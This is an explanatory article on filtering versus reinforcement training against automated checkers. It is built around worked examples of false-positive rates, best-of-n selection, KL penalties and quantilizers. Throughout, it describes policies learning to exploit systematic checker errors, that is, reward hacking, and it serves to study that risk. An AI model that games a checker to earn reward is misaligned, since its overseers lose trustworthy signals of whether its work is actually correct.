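# Why training a generator against a checker needs a robust checker, and filtering needs only an accurate one

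## What is the difference between filtering with a checker and training on it?

Many machine-learning systems pair a generator with a checker. The generator is a model that proposes candidate answers, now usually a large language model (a system trained to produce text). The checker accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, sorts checkers by how they judge answers. Some compare the final answer with an answer key, some run the answer, such as a program that must pass unit tests, and others have a second language model judge it. A checker that is a trained model rather than a fixed program is called a learned checker.

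An engineer can use a checker to filter a generator's output or to train the generator. Filtering means drawing several candidates and keeping one that the checker accepts. Training means adjusting the generator so that it produces accepted answers more often. Both use the same verdicts, but a line of argument in AI safety holds that a checker good enough for filtering may not be good enough for training. On this view, filtering needs only a checker that is accurate on the generator's ordinary output, while training needs one that stays accurate as the generator changes, because training rewards any wrong answer that the checker accepts.

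### Two kinds of error, and an example

A checker's false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, so it depends on the generator as well as the checker. A weaker generator produces a larger share of wrong candidates, which lowers precision even if the checker's error rates stay the same.

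Suppose a generator produces 100 candidates for some problem and the checker sorts them like this:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 | 2 |
| Rejected | 0 | 68 |

The checker judges 98 of the 100 correctly. Its precision is 30 out of 32, or 93.75%. Its false-positive rate is 2 out of 70, a little under 3%, and its false-negative rate is zero.

The example sets false negatives to zero to keep the focus on wrong acceptances, but real checkers make both errors. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers for mathematics and found precision above 99%, but the rules also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, mostly because of an unexpected format. Learned checkers often err more by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark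 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A false negative also harms training, since it removes a signal the generator could have learned from, but it does not reward a wrong answer.

### Filtering leaves the generator alone

To filter, an engineer samples n candidates from the generator, runs the checker on each, and keeps one. If the checker gives scores and the engineer keeps the highest-scoring candidate, the procedure is called best-of-n. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes it as a method that works at inference time and needs no training, only a generator and something to score its outputs.

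In the example, a candidate picked at random is correct 30% of the time without a checker, and 93.75% of the time if it is picked from the 32 that the checker accepts. The generator's base distribution (the distribution of its outputs before any training on the checker) puts 30% of its probability on correct answers, 2% on false positives and 68% on wrong answers that the checker rejects. Filtering discards the 68% and scales up the rest by the same factor, 1/0.32, or 3.125, so correct answers rise from 30% to 93.75% and false positives from 2% to 6.25%. The false positives can do no more harm than that here. A new batch will have the same proportions on average, because the generator has not changed.

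The calculation is this simple only because the checker answers yes or no. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* warns that with graded scores, a larger n raises the risk of reward hacking, where outputs get high scores without the quality the scores are meant to measure.

### Training changes it

Training on a checker is a form of reinforcement learning, which shifts a system toward outputs that earn more reward. Researchers call the generator a policy while it is being trained, and call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the reward is an automatic checker's verdict. Like filtering, training starts by sampling answers and checking them. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the accepted answers, lowers that of the rejected ones, and samples again from the changed policy, repeating this loop hundreds or thousands of times.

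The mathematics behind the third step is the policy gradient, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace from its oldest form to current methods. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces answer y, and R(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the average reward over the policy's own outputs, and its gradient (the direction in which to move the model's adjustable parameters) is

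gradient = average over sampled y of [ R(y) × ∇ log π(y) ].

The term ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. For every sampled answer, training moves the policy in that direction by an amount proportional to the answer's reward.

In practice a raw reward is a noisy signal, so a popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with others to the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the 100 candidates form one group, with reward 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. Each of the 68 rejected answers then gets a weight of about −0.69, and each of the 32 accepted answers, 30 correct and two false positives, gets about +1.46. Gupta and Joshi conclude from a theoretical analysis that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts,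 including false positives.

Filtering becomes training when the checker's verdicts start to change the generator. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a procedure that samples n answers per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on the kept answers, and repeats with the new model. Each round begins with best-of-n, which is filtering, but the procedure counts as training here because the model is fine-tuned on the selected answers.

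Engineers have a standard brake on how far the loop can go. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the definition, which for a policy π and a reference model π₀ reads

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over y of π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number the engineer picks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is needed because a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. According to *From Approximation to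 Emergence* (2026), the penalty discourages raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference model.

The penalty for moving away from the base distribution discourages a policy from exploiting false positives but doesn't prevent it. In the example, a policy that moved all its probability onto the 2% of false positives would be ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, from the base distribution. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies his book, reports that one open training codebase sets β at 0.05. At that setting, the move incurs a penalty of about 0.2 but raises the average reward by 0.68, since the acceptance rate rises from 32% to 100%. Moving onto the correct answers instead would incur a penalty of only 0.06, because they were more common to begin with. The penalty thus favours the correct answers, but a policy that has drifted to the false positives still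 scores well above one that never moved, even after the penalty.

But many current training recipes omit the penalty. Lambert lists the GLM-5 model and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 among those that dropped it. He says that in one of his own group's recipes, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group set β to zero. He adds that a model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty. He also thinks verifiable rewards are much less prone to this kind of over-optimisation than learned reward models. If he is right, the argument applies more strongly to learned checkers than to answer keys and unit tests.

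### Why accuracy does not give robustness

Accuracy is an average over a distribution of inputs. A checker's accuracy on distribution D is the probability that its verdict is right on an input drawn from D. The 98% in the example is accuracy on the base distribution for that one problem. Adversarial robustness is correctness on inputs that a person or process selected or produced because the checker gets them wrong.

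Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have long measured accuracy and robustness separately. As *VanillaBench* (2026) describes, they report each model's clean accuracy on unaltered test images and its robust accuracy under a standardised attack. The gap can be large. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites a classifier with one of the best defences of its day that got 74% of clean images right, but only 43% after small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels.

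A checker's robustness can't be worked out from its accuracy, because accuracy is an average that weights each input by how often it turns up. If the generator produces an empty answer once in a billion tries, the checker's verdict on empty answers changes its accuracy by at most a billionth. A checker that accepts every empty answer will therefore look the same as one that rejects them all on any test set of normal size.

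Two very different checkers could both produce the table above. The first accepts two wrong answers because of arithmetic slips deep inside a long calculation, with no pattern that a policy could learn. The second accepts anything that ends with a stock phrase, and two of the wrong answers happened to end that way. Both score 98%, but the second checker is wrong on every incorrect answer that ends with the phrase. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, the error does not depend on anything else about the question or the answer, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

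Accuracy and robustness can even conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs a classification problem with one dependable feature, which matches the right label 95% of the time, and many weak features that together give over 99% accuracy but that an attacker can alter at will. In this problem, any classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so an ordinary accuracy of 98% limits robust accuracy to 38%, and one of 99% limits it to 19%. The problem is artificial, and the theorem does not imply that a checker of language-model outputs must behave this way, but it does show that high ordinary accuracy does not in general imply high robust accuracy.

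Accuracy on the base distribution remains informative only when there is a limit on how much more likely any answer can become, and filtering meets this condition. If no answer becomes more than k times as likely as it was, false positives that made up 2% of the base distribution can make up at most 2k% of the new one. In the example, k is 3.125 for filtering, which gives the 6.25% found above. Training does not fix k in advance, and if k reaches 50, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the share of false positives.

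### The argument in premises

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a system has a direct incentive to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal, but no direct incentive to exploit one that only evaluates it. Versions of this argument also appear in writing against building agents to maximise a grader's marks, and in writing on whether to train against a misalignment detector or save it for validation. The argument depends on six premises when applied to generators and checkers.

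1. On the generator's ordinary output, false positives are rare compared with correct acceptances.
2. Filtering leaves the generator unchanged, so false positives get through at a rate that the base distribution and the checker fix between them.
3. Training raises the probability of accepted answers, right or wrong, and draws its next candidates from the changed policy.
4. Some false positives are exploitable, and the policy can reach acceptance through them more easily or more reliably than through correct answers.
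5. Training runs long enough to find and reinforce these false positives, and nothing else in the procedure, such as a KL penalty or an independent audit of accepted answers, stops it first.
6. Accuracy on the base distribution puts no useful limit on the checker's error rate over the outputs to which training leads.

The first two points imply that filtering needs a checker that is accurate on what the generator already produces. The other four imply that training needs a checker that is robust on the outputs training can reach. Those may be far fewer than all possible outputs, so the checker doesn't have to be flawless everywhere.

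Some of the premises are more secure than others. The third is close to a description of the algorithm, and so is the second if the checker gives yes-or-no verdicts or the number of samples stays modest. The sixth is supported by the reasoning about averages and by some direct evidence. Huang and colleagues found that certain learned checkers with higher accuracy on a fixed test set were easier to hack once they supplied the reward. The argument is most likely to fail at the fourth and fifth, which are empirical claims about particular checkers, policies and training runs. For example, the checker with the scattered arithmetic slips satisfies the first three premises but not the fourth, and a policy trained on it has no shortcut to learn.

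## When is an accurate checker good enough for filtering?

The argument's first premise is that false positives are rare compared with correct acceptances. A short formula shows how rare they must be for filtering, and the answer depends on the generator as much as on the checker.

### The success rate and its ceiling

For a given problem, let p be the probability that a candidate from the generator is correct, t the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of incorrect candidates it accepts. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = tp, and the probability that it is accepted at all is s = a + f(1 − p).

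Suppose an engineer samples n candidates, submits one at random from those that the checker accepts, and submits nothing if it accepts none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that

probability of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor, a/s, is the checker's precision. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate. It rejects each candidate with probability 1 − s, so it rejects all n with probability (1 − s)^n. The two factors multiply because a random choice among the accepted candidates does not favour correct or wrong ones.

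In the running example, p = 0.30, t = 1 and f = 2/70, so a = 0.30 and s = 0.32.

| Candidates sampled | Chance that the checker accepts at least one | Chance of submitting a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 30% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% | 80.1% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 99.96% | 93.7% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 93.75% |

The success rate rises quickly and then levels off at a/s. More samples can't raise it further because they only make it more likely that there is an accepted candidate to submit. A thousand extra samples would contain about 300 correct answers and 20 false positives, the same 15 to 1 ratio as before.

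With few samples, false positives lower the success rate only slightly. Iyengar shows that the loss is at most n × f(1 − p), compared with a checker that has the same t and no false positives. With five samples in the example, such a checker would succeed 83.2% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the real one.

False negatives, by contrast, hurt most when samples are few. With a single sample the formula reduces to tp, which is never more than p, so filtering one candidate can only lose correct answers. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, where a language model judged each proposed repair. With one attempt per task, filtering cut the share of resolved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%. With more attempts, the main effect of a false negative is extra sampling. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that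 sampling until the checker accepts something takes 1/s draws on average, which is about three in the example. If the checker rejected half of the correct answers, this would take about six draws, and the ceiling would fall to 88%.

Rearranging their result shows that the ceiling on the success rate with filtering is p(1 − p)(t − f)/s higher than the unfiltered success rate p. A checker therefore helps only if it accepts correct candidates at a higher rate than wrong ones (t > f). If t equals f, filtering is no better than picking a candidate at random.

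The formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent. Iyengar notes that it does not account for duplicates and near-duplicates, which may bias the results, especially when n is large.

### Rare compared with correct answers

Written as odds, the ceiling is easier to read:

correct acceptances : false positives = (p / (1 − p)) × (t / f).

The first ratio comes from the generator and is 30 to 70 in the example. The second comes from the checker and is 35. Multiplying them gives odds of 15 to 1.

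If the same checker is used on a much harder problem, where only 0.1% of candidates are correct, it still accepts every correct answer and its false-positive rate is still about 2.9%. It now accepts about 29 wrong answers for each correct one, so precision falls from 93.75% to about 3.4%, while accuracy falls only from 98% to about 97%. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because a checker that rejected everything would be 99.9% accurate without accepting a single correct answer.

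To get back to accepting 15 correct answers for every wrong one on the hard problem, the checker would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 15,000. False positives therefore have to be rare relative to p, the fraction of generated answers that are correct. If p is small and the false-positive rate f is about as large, roughly half of the accepted answers are wrong, even if the checker accepts every correct one.

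This matters because people sample many times mostly on problems that the generator usually gets wrong. Some of these problems are much harder than the average success rate suggests. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, but almost never solves 44 of them. The formula applies to each problem separately, so a filter with a high ceiling on the average problem may have a very low one on those 44.

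### Programs that pass the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for computer programs on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python exercises whose unit tests leave some behaviour unchecked. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ extend these benchmarks with many hidden tests. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

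One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

Weaker models had lower ceilings because a larger share of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Several models had a ceiling below the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, then the strongest model in the comparison, so no amount of sampling against those tests would let them match it. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and the link between ability and precision was stronger on those tasks.

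Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does damage. They gave a correct program one point, an empty submission zero, and a false positive a penalty of zero to eight points. With a penalty of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. They included no penalty for computation, so only the false positives limited the number of attempts.

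Later attempts are worse than earlier ones, even though each sample is a fresh draw, because tasks differ in difficulty. In Stroebl and colleagues' simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt succeeds 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept 25% of wrong programs in both groups. The ceiling formula gives 96% for the easy tasks and 37% for the hard ones.

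Most easy tasks have an accepted program after the first few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where most accepted programs are wrong. The share of submissions that are wrong rises from 16% with one attempt to 28% with very many. On a hard task, an accepted program does more harm than good on average if the harm from a false positive is more than 0.6 times the benefit of a correct program.

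Whether the best number of samples is small depends on the penalty for false positives and on the model. If false positives carry no penalty, extra samples never lower the expected number of correct submissions. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, false positives rose more slowly with extra samples, so the best number of samples was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between models.

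### Two quantities under one name

Two years later, Iyengar returned to the same question and reported an apparently opposite result. On HumanEval+, the false-positive rate rose with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between ability and false-positive rate was 0.97 across 17 models, where 1 would mean identical orderings. On MBPP+, it was 0.95 across ten models. The false-positive rate also rose with ability across three models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

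Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision, whereas Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is f. Iyengar calls the result a replication, but it is better read as a second finding about the same programs, because the HumanEval and MBPP samples come from data that Stroebl and colleagues released. The CodeContests result is newer evidence, for which Iyengar ran 80,403 programs.

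Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct, and the tests accept all of those plus 1.5% of the 900 wrong ones. About 14 wrong programs get through, or 12% of the accepted ones. A strong model writes 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, and the tests accept 31% of the wrong ones. That lets 31 wrong programs through, but they are only 3% of the accepted ones. The tests catch far fewer of the strong model's mistakes, and yet its accepted programs are more trustworthy, because it makes so few mistakes to begin with. (The success rates here are invented for the illustration.)

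Iyengar also found that part of the rise in f can be avoided when the checker gives a score and the engineer sets a threshold for acceptance. The evidence comes from 19 reward models scoring answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. After that, only nine of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce. The larger model had been getting higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. Engineers can't make this adjustment with unit tests, because unit tests have no threshold.

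### A checker's accuracy belongs to a pair

A checker's accuracy is an average over a generator's outputs, so it can change a lot when the generator changes, even if the problems stay the same.

Gupta and Joshi's survey mentions a checker whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator grew stronger. The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used each of 15 language models as both a generator and a checker. The checker saw a problem and a proposed solution but no answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before judging the solution correct or incorrect. The mathematics part covered 2,347 problems.

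The checker, Alibaba's large open model Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate was 32% with the first generator and 83% with the second. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap is unlikely to come from the two generators failing on different problems. If half of the candidates were correct and the checker accepted all of the correct ones, precision would be 76% with the first generator and 55% with the second.

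The likely cause is that weak and strong generators make different kinds of mistakes. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Strong generators tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate language model that checked the solutions for surface errors also found fewer in those from stronger generators. But the comparison is between different models, not between stages of a single generator as it improves.

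The difficulty of the problem also matters. Checkers accepted correct answers less often on hard problems than on easy ones. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. The ceiling therefore tends to be lower on hard problems, because both p and t are lower.

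In these data, with GPT-4o as the checker on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by only 2.5 after it. In the odds formula, the smaller model starts with a lower p, but the checker also has a lower f on its mistakes, which makes up for part of the difference. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the lower p had the larger effect. Filtering helped strong generators much less, adding at most about ten points whether the checker was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so a better checker helped little there.

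An engineer who changes the generator therefore has to measure the checker again. Iyengar proposes running a pilot before deciding how many samples to draw and how much checking to do. The engineer samples candidates from the generator that will be used, typically 8 to 64 per task, and labels each one correct or wrong. In tests on new tasks, plans based on such pilots came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight.

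A pilot of that size is enough for ordinary problems but not for very hard ones. To be 95% confident that f is below 1 in 15,000, an engineer would need to see the checker reject about 45,000 wrong candidates in a row. Labeling only the accepted candidates takes less work, and it measures precision, which determines whether the filter is good enough. On the hard problem above, a few dozen labels would be enough to show that almost everything the checker accepted was wrong.

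### Asking more judges

An obvious way to improve a checker is to run it several times, or run several checkers, and take the majority verdict. This works well if the errors are independent. If nine checkers each had an independent 30% chance of wrongly accepting a given answer, a majority would accept it only about 10% of the time.

The errors of language-model judges aren't independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. When one judge accepts a wrong answer, the others tend to accept it too, and the same judge tends to accept it again when rerun.

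Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability q of being accepted on a single call to a judge. A majority vote over many calls almost always accepts a candidate if q is above one half and almost always rejects it if q is below one half. Voting therefore removes false positives that the judge accepts on a minority of calls, but makes those it accepts on most calls more likely to get through. If the judge gives a candidate the same verdict every time, q is either 0 or 1 and repeated calls change nothing.

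Whether this lowers precision depends on how voting affects correct answers as well. Let T₁ and F₁ be the acceptance rates of correct and wrong candidates with one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates with a majority of k calls. Voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁,

which means that it raises wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

An example from Iyengar's proof shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct, and judges always accept nine in ten of these and always reject the rest. Of the wrong candidates, 60% have a q of 0.75 and the others have a q of 0.05. One call accepts 47% of the wrong candidates on average, and precision is 56%. A majority vote over very many calls accepts all the wrong candidates with a q of 0.75 and none with a q of 0.05. It therefore accepts 60% of the wrong candidates but still 90% of the correct ones, and precision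 drops to 50%.

If every correct candidate instead had a q of 0.6, voting would raise the share of correct candidates accepted from 60% to 100%. Precision would rise from 46% to 53%, even though voting would also accept more wrong candidates.

Iyengar found both patterns in existing verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. Each call went to a judge picked at random, so the data describe panels rather than one judge asked repeatedly. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The rate for wrong answers rose more in proportion, and the ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. But the average ceiling hardly changed, and the success rate moved by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the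 extra calls mostly wasted money.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting over nine judge calls cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised correct ones by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, and success with 64 samples rose by 4.8 points. But when the budget was fixed and a verdict used as much of it as a new candidate, always asking for nine verdicts did 3.8 points worse than the best plan, because it left less of the budget for sampling.

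## Do very large sample counts remove the difference?

A filter that checks enough candidates will eventually encounter even a very rare false positive. If it selects that candidate, filtering ends in the same bad answer that training might have produced. The difference between filtering and training therefore depends partly on the number of samples, but also on how the filter chooses among them and whether the chosen ones influence what the generator produces next.

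### The n-fold limit

Suppose that some type of output, such as an empty answer, has probability e under the base distribution. Each sample avoids it with probability 1 − e, so n independent samples all avoid it with probability (1 − e)^n. Therefore

probability that the type appears among n samples = 1 − (1 − e)^n ≤ n × e.

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. A filter can only return a candidate it has received, so the probability of returning this type is also at most n × e, whatever scores the checker gives. Best-of-n can therefore make any type of output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

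Let e be one in a million. A batch of 100 samples has about a 0.01% chance of containing the type, so best-of-100 will return it in at most one batch in 10,000, even if the checker gives it the highest possible score. The flaw hardly matters at that scale. But a batch of one million samples has about a 63% chance of containing the type, so the same flaw can ruin best-of-a-million. For an even chance of seeing the type, the engineer needs about 0.69/e samples, or 690,000 here, and has to draw them again for every problem because the generator hasn't changed.

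The limit can also be expressed as a KL divergence. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the share of the base distribution that scores lower than a given output. Best-of-n returns that output only if the other n − 1 samples score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n samples could be the winner. Its probability is therefore multiplied by n × u^(n−1), which is n at the very top of the ranking and close to zero for most outputs when n is large. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns gives

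KL(best-of-n ‖ base) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if no two outputs have the same score, and an upper bound if some do. It comes to 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 12.8 for one million, compared with 3.9 for a policy that produced only the false positives of the running example. By this measure a million samples is a very long way to move, as far as a policy that produced only outputs that used to turn up once in 368,000 tries. But each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats once n is large, which makes sampling an expensive way to get there. (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), use the formula to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning.)

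Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) bases a decision rule on the same kind of limit. A quantilizer takes the top-scoring share q of the base distribution and samples from it in proportion to the original probabilities. Outputs in that share become 1/q times as likely and all others become impossible, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q). If outputs from the base distribution do harm c on average, the quantilizer's outputs do at most c/q on average. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful or which scores are wrong, but it is only useful if c is small.

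### Yes-or-no checkers

Choosing randomly among accepted candidates works almost exactly like a quantilizer. In the running example, the checker accepts the top 32% of the base distribution, so with enough samples the filter is a quantilizer with q = 0.32.

When filtering picks at random from the accepted candidates, its success rate levels off as the sample count grows instead of falling, even when very rare false positives turn up. If a false positive has a one-in-a-million chance of being generated on each try, a batch of a million candidates has a 63% chance of containing it. But a random pick from the 320,000 or so accepted candidates returns it only about three times in a million.

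There is no reason to keep sampling once the checker accepts a candidate, because another accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct. Iyengar tested this in simulations based on measured error rates for CodeContests programs. Stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate as a fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less of the sampling budget. Using the remainder on problems that had no accepted program yet raised the success rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The gain was small partly because none of the generators ever solved most of the problems.

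### Problems that the generator cannot solve

If the generator never produces a correct answer to a problem, every accepted candidate is a false positive, so sampling until the checker accepts something always ends in a wrong answer. With the running example's false-positive rate of 2.9%, the first acceptance takes 35 samples on average. If the number of samples is fixed instead, the filter submits a wrong answer 2.9% of the time with one sample, 25% with ten, and 94% with 100.

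The success rate here is already zero, so more samples can't lower it. They do raise the chance that the checker approves a wrong answer, which an engineer would then get instead of an empty result. To keep that chance below 10%, the engineer could draw at most three candidates.

Problems like this occur in practice. Iyengar counts 26 of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted agent systems resolved. Suppose a generator that could solve none of these 26 tasks attempted them all, and a checker with a false-positive rate of 2.9% judged its attempts. With one attempt per task, the checker would probably accept at most one wrong repair in total. With 100 attempts per task, it would accept at least one wrong repair for about 25 of the tasks.

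A low acceptance rate gives some warning that the generator may be unable to solve a problem. In the running example, the checker accepts 32% of candidates on a problem that the generator can often solve, but only 2.9% on one that it can't. If an engineer has measured the checker's error rates on similar problems, an acceptance rate close to the false-positive rate f suggests that nearly all the accepted candidates are wrong. This estimate is rough for a single problem, because at a 2.9% rate, 100 samples contain only about three acceptances.

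### When the highest score wins

Many filters return the candidate with the highest score. With these filters, a larger n can lower the success rate even on problems that the generator often solves. Iyengar derives the success rate by sorting scores into bins. Let R be the share of candidates that score in a given bin or below it, and R′ the share that score below it. The highest-scoring of n samples falls in that bin with probability R^n − R′^n. The success rate is the sum, over all bins, of this probability times the bin's precision (the share of its candidates that are correct). As n grows, the top bin's probability approaches 1, so the success rate approaches that bin's precision.

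Suppose the checker in the running example gives scores, and it scores its two false positives above the 30 correct answers. The lowest bin then holds 68% of candidates, the middle bin 30% and the top bin 2%. Only the middle bin contains correct answers, so the chance of submitting one is 0.98^n − 0.68^n. If the checker instead scores the correct answers highest, the chance is 1 − 0.7^n. The table gives values for both cases.

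| Candidates sampled | Random choice among accepted | Highest score, correct answers on top | Highest score, false positives on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 94.2% | 80.5% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 99.7% | 72.2% |
| 100 | 93.75% | almost 100% | 13.3% |

When the checker also produces false positives, the success rate peaks at eight samples and then falls. Best-of-16 returns a false positive 28% of the time, and best-of-100 87% of the time.

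The usual measures of a checker's quality barely reflect this. If a score threshold separates the top two bins from the lowest one, the checker is still 98% accurate. Even in the bad case, a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time, because it beats 68 of the 70 wrong answers. Both figures are averages over the whole base distribution, whereas best-of-100 returns candidates mostly from the top few percent of scores. An engineer who plans to use best-of-1,000 would learn more from labelling the winners of several such runs than typical candidates.

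Pooling results across many problems can also make a scored checker look better than it is. Iyengar found this for the language model that judged repairs on SWE-bench Verified. A correct repair outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the comparison pooled all tasks, but only 75% of the time when both repairs were for the same task. The model gave higher average scores to tasks that agents solved more often, which helps distinguish easy tasks from hard ones but doesn't help choose among repairs for the same task.

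With real checkers, picking the top-scoring answer can do better or worse than filtering. Weaver combines the verdicts of many weak checkers into a single score. Iyengar found that when Llama-3.1-70B wrote 4 to 64 candidate answers per MATH-500 problem, the one Weaver scored highest was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA's science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for filtering with a single call to a judge.

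### The peak at 400 samples

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, reported a peak like the one in the last column of the table. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned a language model to write solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the checker, to predict the label. On new problems, they returned the solution with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

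When the generator and checker each had six billion parameters, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that larger searches were more likely to find solutions that fooled the checker. If so, many of those solutions must have been rare. Under the n-fold limit, a search with 400 samples could select a type of solution that made up one in 10,000 at most 4% of the time, but a search with 4,000 could select it up to 40% of the time.

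In another of their experiments, a large generator with a small checker did much better than a small generator with a large checker, which they took as a sign that the checker often relied on coarse rules of thumb. This makes the explanation more plausible, because a checker of that kind is likely to make systematic errors, and some wrong solutions will fit its rules better than most correct ones do. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a majority vote among several top-ranked solutions could improve accuracy further. Like a quantilizer, the vote stops the single highest score from deciding the result.

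The peak was found with a small, old checker, and there is little evidence on current ones. Iyengar's results for top-score selection stop at 64 candidates, so they can't show a decline that starts in the hundreds. The low accuracy on GPQA shows that a recent scoring system can rank wrong answers too highly, but not that the problem gets worse as n grows.

### Search that builds on its own winners

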